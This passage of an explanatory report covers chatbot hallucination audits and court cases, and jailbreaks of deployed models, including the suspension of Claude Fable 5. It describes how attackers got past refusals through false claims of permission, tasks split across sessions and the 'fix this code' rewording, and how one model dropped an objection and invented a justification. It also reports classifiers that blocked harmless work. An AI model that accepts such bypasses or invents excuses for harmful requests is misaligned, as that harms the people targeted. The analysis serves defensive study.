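Reported times were longer in Anthropic's bounty programme. Participants who found universal jailbreaks for the old pair of classifiers reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk jailbreak of the final system took 30 hours. These figures are not comparable with AISI's, because the participants had different skills and tools and estimated their own hours. They also exclude the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. If 50 people spend 30 hours each and one succeeds, the reported time is 30 hours, but the total effort is 1,500 hours.

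A search of several hours, or even 100, would discourage a curious amateur but not a well-funded group. AISI also found the increase only for certain models and kinds of request, and safeguards still varied between models. The classifiers in Anthropic's two studies covered only CBRN weapons, so a long search for a jailbreak on those subjects is no evidence that jailbreaks for fraud or harassment would take as long to find in the same model.

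## Hallucinations recorded in everyday use

Evidence about hallucinations outside the laboratory comes from audits and records of harm. In an audit, researchers ask public chatbots realistic questions and grade the answers to calculate a failure rate. Records such as court decisions show what happened when someone relied on a false answer, but nobody knows how many similar answers went unnoticed or did no harm.

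### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

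The 45% figure includes problems with sourcing and missing context as well as accuracy, so it is not a hallucination rate. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. A true statement with a link to the wrong page could count as a sourcing failure. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant had them in more than 24%. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%.

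The 20% includes both outdated answers and inventions. In late May 2025, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. One of them, Copilot, gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity supplied two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and altered a third. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations.

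The graders worked for broadcasters, which have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users ask for this, and the instruction may have made sourcing problems more common. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used somewhat different methods and only a few hundred answers each.

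The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots refused to answer 31% of news questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while their rate of false information nearly doubled. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers reward guessing, but chatbots also gained web search in that period, which gave them more information to answer with.

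Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a newer audit of the errors chatbots make when they search. Over two weeks in February 2026, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their colleagues asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in the same day's BBC reports. About 12% of all 12,600 answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a check without multiple-choice options, which is closer to how people ask questions.

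More than 70% of the errors came from the search, when the chatbot either found nothing relevant or answered from a related page that gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot found an English page with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always answered correctly. These errors have a different cause from the guessed birthdays in the statistical theory, and training a model to recognise gaps in its memory would not necessarily prevent them.

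Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions did much worse when the researchers made one detail in each question false, such as who had said something. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Noticing the mistake did not always lead to a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

Chatbots seem to handle well-known falsehoods better. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots probably do better with prominent propaganda because journalists have already published corrections of it, which they haven't done for a detail that one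 user misremembers.

The failure rate in an audit of chatbots' news answers can also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on elections and found that 90% of their answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

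### Public services and answers that change overnight

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested the consistency of several leading chatbots by asking them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Its fact checkers graded how accurate, up to date and consistent the answers were, how open they were about sources and uncertainty, and how fairly they treated civic questions.

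In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But some gave old policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

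Chatbots are hard to test informally because their answers are inconsistent. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, nine out of ten people who ask it once will see no error. Answers can change because the model generates words partly at random, the search returns different pages, or the developer has updated the product.

Errors can also persist after a correction is available. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave false answers both before and after the charity published articles about the claims.

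### Financial questions

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a British audit by Saturn, which sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. The 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on hard questions.

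Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. This is a very demanding standard. If an answer needs eight such items and a model includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass only 43% of the time, which happens to be the average Saturn found. Most of the failures that Randall describes were omissions. Multiplying each share by 57% gives the approximate share of all answers:

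| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other | 36.1% | 21% |

About one answer in 29 therefore contained an invented rule. The true hallucination rate is probably higher, since the "other" failures may include wrong figures. Saturn has a commercial reason to show that consumer chatbots are unreliable, but the breakdown makes its results more informative than the 57% figure alone.

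An omission can harm a user as much as a false statement, for example if the answer leaves out a tax deadline. Omissions are also harder to catch, because every sentence in the answer may be accurate when checked against its source. Rewarding a model for abstaining would not fix this, because the model may have learned the missing fact and still left it out.

The consumer organisation Which? found that chatbots missed a false premise it had planted in a question about the yearly limit on ISAs, which are tax-free British savings accounts. It also found that ChatGPT told users travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, which is untrue for British residents who do not need a visa.

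### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the most detailed public record of harm. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, usually a citation. The list had about 712 entries in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

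The false citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case with the invented *Varghese* decision, led to a penalty for Mata's lawyers. They filed their brief on 1 March 2023, and two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases in it. In April, Judge Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They filed text that ChatGPT had written, and did not admit where it came from until late May.

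On 22 June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed a decision. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their conscious avoidance and their false and misleading statements. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth earlier.

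Later courts have also taken lawyers' honesty into account. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that relied on them, which the court called a cover-up. The fees and penalties in that case totaled $110,204, the largest amount in the database for a US case involving a lawyer.

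Of the database's US entries, 885 concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 record a professional sanction, and some entries record only a warning. Some of the errors came from tools other than ChatGPT. Most entries do not identify the tool, but 30 to 40 of the US lawyers' cases name a product made for lawyers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues found hallucinations in this kind of tool in 2024.

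The count also cannot give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many court filings used AI. The count may rise because more people use AI, because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases, or because more people report decisions to Charlotin. If courts identified 5% of fake citations one year and 20% the next, the count would quadruple even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

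Better detection probably does not explain the whole increase, though. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by October. Detection and reporting would have had to improve 15-fold in one year to explain the 2025 increase. Since models were becoming more accurate over this period, wider use is the most likely explanation for much of the rest. In November 2026, Stanford researchers used the documented cases to calibrate detectors of AI-written text and estimate AI use in four state courts. Similar work could eventually supply the missing total.

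### Consulting reports

Invented references have also reached paying clients. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed the use of GPT-4o in a corrected version, which kept the same recommendations.

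Hale (2026) reports in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that KPMG had a similar problem the following year, when one of its publications on AI contained many hallucinations. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and so benefits from concern about the problem, warned that invented citations were becoming more common.

The court and consulting records over-represent invented references, because anyone with a library catalogue or legal database can show that a source does not exist. A false figure attributed to a real source takes longer to find, and a reader may not have access to that source.

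### Who is liable for a false answer

The lawyers in these cases were responsible for what they filed, whatever tool they used. The law is less settled when a customer relies on a company's chatbot, or when a chatbot makes a false claim about someone other than the user.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about false information from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. It also linked to a page of the airline's website that contradicted this. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.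 The decision was on a small claim and does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not establish whether the chatbot used a language model.

In May 2026, a German court considered a complaint by two related publishers in Munich about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the summary described the company as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested this search. The summary cited a law firm's article that was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

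In LG München I (2026), Munich's regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law gives search engines some protection because they only point to other people's pages and could not realistically check them all. The court held that this protection did not apply because Google's summary made claims that none of the linked pages contained, and Google could check the summary against those pages. It also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had not made the claims.

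Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally remove liability for making it. The summary read as a complete answer, with no warning that it might be unreliable, and would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The ruling is an interim injunction, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. But Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* cites decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar conclusions under different branches of German law. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for the whole country.

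### Whether users check

Google's argument depends partly on what users do. Analysis Group (2026) describes a research review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey, who found that studies often confuse scepticism, verification and reliance. A person may doubt an answer without checking it, or use it in a decision despite the doubt. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT itself whether *Varghese* was real, so his scepticism did not lead to useful verification.

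People probably check AI answers too little. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. In BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Surveys like this measure how much people say they trust AI, but not how often they open a link to check an answer.

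AISI estimated that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election. In its tests, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine. Some users may still have learned something false, but the average gain suggests that hallucinations do not outweigh the accurate information people get from chatbots.

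### How harm can grow while the error rate falls

The number of false answers people accept depends on how many questions they ask, what share of the answers are false and what share of those they catch. Suppose people ask a million questions a day, 10% of the answers are false and users catch half of the errors. They accept 50,000 false answers a day. If they then ask four million questions a day, the error rate falls to 4% and they catch only a quarter of the errors, they accept 120,000 a day.

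Users may check answers less often because the models have improved. If checking an answer takes five minutes and one answer in ten is wrong, a user finds an error after 50 minutes of checking on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes more than eight hours. Skipping the check then makes sense for a trivial question, but someone who has lost the habit of checking may also skip it for a court filing. People may also use a more reliable model for more important work, where each remaining error would do more harm.

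The increase in court cases fits this account but does not prove it, because the database does not show how much of the increase comes from wider use and how much from less checking. A larger total also does not mean that the average user is worse off. If people would otherwise have asked a less reliable source, switching to a chatbot reduces the number of false answers they receive.

Error rates differed by language and between free and paid models. In the Stanford audit, all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% accuracy compared with 89% to 91% for the other five regional services. In Saturn's tests, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so the people least able to pay for a financial adviser may also get the least reliable answers from a chatbot.

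## Jailbreaks recorded in deployed models, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Evidence of jailbreaks outside laboratory tests comes mainly from attackers' mistakes and from accounts that developers caught. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that some attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save these logs on the machine they run on. These attackers had used AI models to write malicious software, run criminal operations on a larger scale and search for vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an intruder in.

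### How attackers got past refusals

Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the logs. Attackers usually told the model that they were allowed to do the work. Some claimed to own the computers they were targeting. Others called the task a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find security flaws. A few split a risky job across several sessions or described it in neutral words. These methods resemble the ordinary persuasion in the Wharton experiments more than the ciphers that Anthropic's red-teamers used.

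It is hard to train a model to resist false claims of permission, because security professionals do break into systems with the owner's consent, and a model that refused them all would be useless to them. Nick Biasini of Talos made this point in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), saying that models are "in a tough spot", although he had hoped for more protection than he saw. An honest tester and a criminal may send the same words, so a classifier that reads only the words cannot tell them apart.

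One operator asked for a tool to flood a target with traffic, saying it was for testing the protection on a home network. The model asked about the target, accepted the answer and built the tool. It began to object only later, when the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Talos concluded that guardrails "accomplished little" when they did engage. That is slightly harsh here, because the operator knew little about programming and had to keep persuading the model to help with repairs.

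In another log, a model objected to a plan to email tens of millions of people, calling it "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model withdrew its objection and added its own explanation of why the lists carried other companies' names, but the lists contradicted it. The exchange contained a jailbreak and something very like a hallucination, since the model's false explanation made the request look acceptable.

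Talos found that how much AI helped attackers depended largely on their existing skill. Skilled attackers built effective systems for breaking into computers or finding unknown flaws, while novices produced tools that worked poorly and could not improve them. But people of middling skill could still do damage. A French-speaking operator, whom Talos rated a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to automate attacks based on published research about a known flaw. Axios reports that the system scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 of them.

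The logs are good evidence that a simple claim of permission can work on several companies' models, but not of how often it works, because attackers who expose their own records may not be typical and nobody knows how many others gave up after a refusal.

### The laboratories' reports, and what they miss

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, but these accounts tended to be the most dangerous.

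Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this increase.

The only account described as reaching 100 belonged to a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and let it carry out much of the operation by itself. They broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 recognised attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but stood out for how much of the work they had automated.

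Google Cloud gives examples of attackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, which fits what Talos found. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers had for the first time found criminals using a zero-day exploit that the researchers believe AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

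All these records undercount successful misuse. Talos had only the logs that attackers exposed by mistake, Anthropic can report only the accounts it catches, and Guru and colleagues studied only the cases detailed enough to classify. A prompt that gets past a classifier also evades one of the systems that would have reported it. Some attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using stolen company accounts, whose activity could pass for a customer's. When one model refused, another attacker finished the job with an uncensored one. A downloaded model need not send its developer any record of its use.

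The undercount also distorts the picture of who the attackers are. Suppose a model has 900 clumsy attackers and 100 skilled ones, and the developer catches 90% of the clumsy and 20% of the skilled. Skilled attackers would then make up 10% of all attackers, but about 2% of those caught and nearly half of those missed. The reports can also overstate harm, since a ban does not prove that the attacker got anything useful.

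### The safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company wrote in its launch post that it expected determined attempts to get around the safeguards, because criminals could profit from the model's abilities. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

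Anthropic later published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, are normal work for professionals but dangerous in other hands.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other available models can already find.
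- Benign uses include debugging and fixing simple or known flaws.

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also deliberately block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin.

The purpose of the margin is easier to see in a simplified example, where a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. If it blocks everything above 80, an attacker who can make a 90 look like a 75 gets through. If it blocks everything above 40, the same disguise fails, but the classifier also blocks all the harmless requests that score between 40 and 80. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a weak jailbreak would tend to unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

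According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic said blocked requests fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate was much higher for some kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

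Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that this overrode contracts promising some customers no retention, and that Anthropic said it would not train on the data. Staff can search the stored conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. This should be particularly useful against attackers who split up a task, since the pieces may look suspicious only when someone reads them together, although the attacker will already have the answers by then.

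Anthropic built these layers because it thought each would sometimes fail. It said that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to develop and detect successful attacks quickly. On this view, a single jailbreak is weak evidence that the safeguards have failed. The developer then needs to define failure in advance, but in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to do that.

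SecurityWeek reports that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, said shortly after Fable 5's release that he had "liberated" it. Anthropic disputed this. The security expert Bruce Schneier sided with Anthropic's critics, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

0DIN, a bug-bounty firm, counted 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension interrupted the testing, so 11 is a minimum. The drop is still large enough to suggest progress, although the counts do not measure how much harm any of the jailbreaks could do.

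### The Amazon report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had also tested Fable 5. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of the firm Luta Security, to review the report. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues". When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote corrections, and the researchers manually turned its output into scripts that tested the corrections.

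The rewording matters because a model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

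The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) wrote a script that called Fable 5 repeatedly to see when it would stop working, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m.

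### Whether the government had good reason

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing people to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

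On the day of the directive, Anthropic had called the bypass narrow and the flaws it revealed minor and already known. It said the directive contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

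In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and Anthropic declined to do so voluntarily. The accounts differ on whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the model a national security threat. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic announced its fix on 30 June, so it probably could not have produced one in 90 minutes. Amodei was therefore probably refusing to withdraw the model while the company worked on the flaw.

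Anthropic later tested its claim about weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. These results are strong evidence against the claim that the Amazon researchers had obtained dangerous information, but weaker evidence against the worry that they had found a dangerous technique. The researchers' code contained flaws that were known or deliberately planted, so the results cannot show whether the same request would lead Fable 5 to find flaws in harder code that every other model would miss.

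Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. She argued that defenders need a model to fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests for them, and that this was "not a guardrail bypass" (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). By the usual definition it was a jailbreak, since Fable 5 had refused much the same task when it was worded differently, but her objection shows that the jailbreak unlocked little.

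Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that taking them away from defenders was itself dangerous. The letter is useful evidence of what other models can do. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

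The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If Semafor's source was right, even a complete assessment of the Amazon report would not be enough to judge whether the suspension was reasonable.

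### What changed before Fable 5 came back

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted.

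Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block one technique, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who finds a different wording. The fix may not have made much difference to the original technique either, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Moussouris's account of the experiment mentions a refusal only from Fable 5.

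The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. Moussouris had predicted this, writing that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did not publish the number of extra false positives, but even a low rate could affect many people. If ten in every million coding requests were malicious uses of the technique, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless requests for every ten attacks it stopped.

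Cisco Talos calls the disadvantage that safeguards create for defenders a "safety penalty". During a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Attackers who use models without safeguards do not face this delay.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5's biology safeguards changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The alternative was to delay the whole model's release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

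Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower version of the classifier on 7 August. Staff had retrained it on rewritten rules that described harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

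The 85% figure measures the reduction in blocking, not the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not say what share of harmful requests the classifier missed. Even so, the size of the reduction suggests that most of the biology questions blocked at launch were harmless.

A better classifier cannot fully solve the problem for professionals, because a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon may need the same information. Anthropic has therefore set up verification programmes for security and life science professionals, which give approved users looser safeguards. Verifying users before a conversation starts also counters the tactic in the Talos logs, where attackers needed only to say that they had permission. It would not stop an attacker who had stolen an approved user's account.

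### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how serious one jailbreak was. After the model returned, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

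| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
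| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

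Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given the attacker a way into a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that produces the same output today has zero capability gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

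Amazon's technique would score high on the scale for ease and discoverability, because it was extremely simple and, after June, public. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, its capability gain was zero and it would be rated CJS-0. An official who believed that the same request could draw out Mythos-level abilities would give it a higher score for capability gain. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have made clear to both sides that they needed to try the technique on code whose flaws other models cannot find.

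Measuring how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools makes sense for a single decision, since blocking information that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. It works less well across the industry. If several developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can rate its own jailbreaks as minor because the other models offer the same capability. The baseline would keep rising even if total harm rose with it.

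Another problem is who decides the score. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. He adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A shared scale would make disputes over severity clearer, but a developer could still score a report low and do nothing.

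Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the proposal a significant step and compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to rank ordinary software flaws. Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft in late November 2026, and there is no sign that other developers or the government have adopted it.

### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

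In July 2026, after Fable 5 had returned, Pliny the Liberator said he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. This was a more serious claim than his claim in June. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 dates from 30 June, so it does not contradict him.

He does not appear to have published the technique since, and neither Anthropic nor an independent tester has publicly confirmed it. His record makes the claim worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which tasks the technique got the model to perform, how reliably it worked and whether the answers were any good. Anthropic had by then opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, where he could have proved the claim without making the method public.

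Withholding a jailbreak keeps others from copying it, but unless the developer learns how it works, the flaw remains for anyone else who finds it. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so even if the technique worked in July, it may not work on the current model.

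## Whether these failures belong to the same problem as aligning superintelligence

When OpenAI divided its teams in 2023, it treated fixing ChatGPT's failures and aligning superintelligence as different problems. Whether that is right depends partly on what "alignment" means. If an aligned model is one that tries to do what its developer wants, a jailbreak is an alignment failure, and so is a hallucination when the model could have said that it didn't know. If the problem is finding out whether a very capable model secretly has goals of its own, the two failures are much less relevant.

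### The case for separation

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022), Paul Christiano, who worked with Jan Leike on the research that led to RLHF, counts some chatbot failures as misalignment. His examples are ChatGPT making up facts, ChatGPT defending them when challenged, and chatbots helping users break the law when their developers would prefer they didn't. The title suggests that chatbot failures are a separate problem, and one reader complained that it was misleading.

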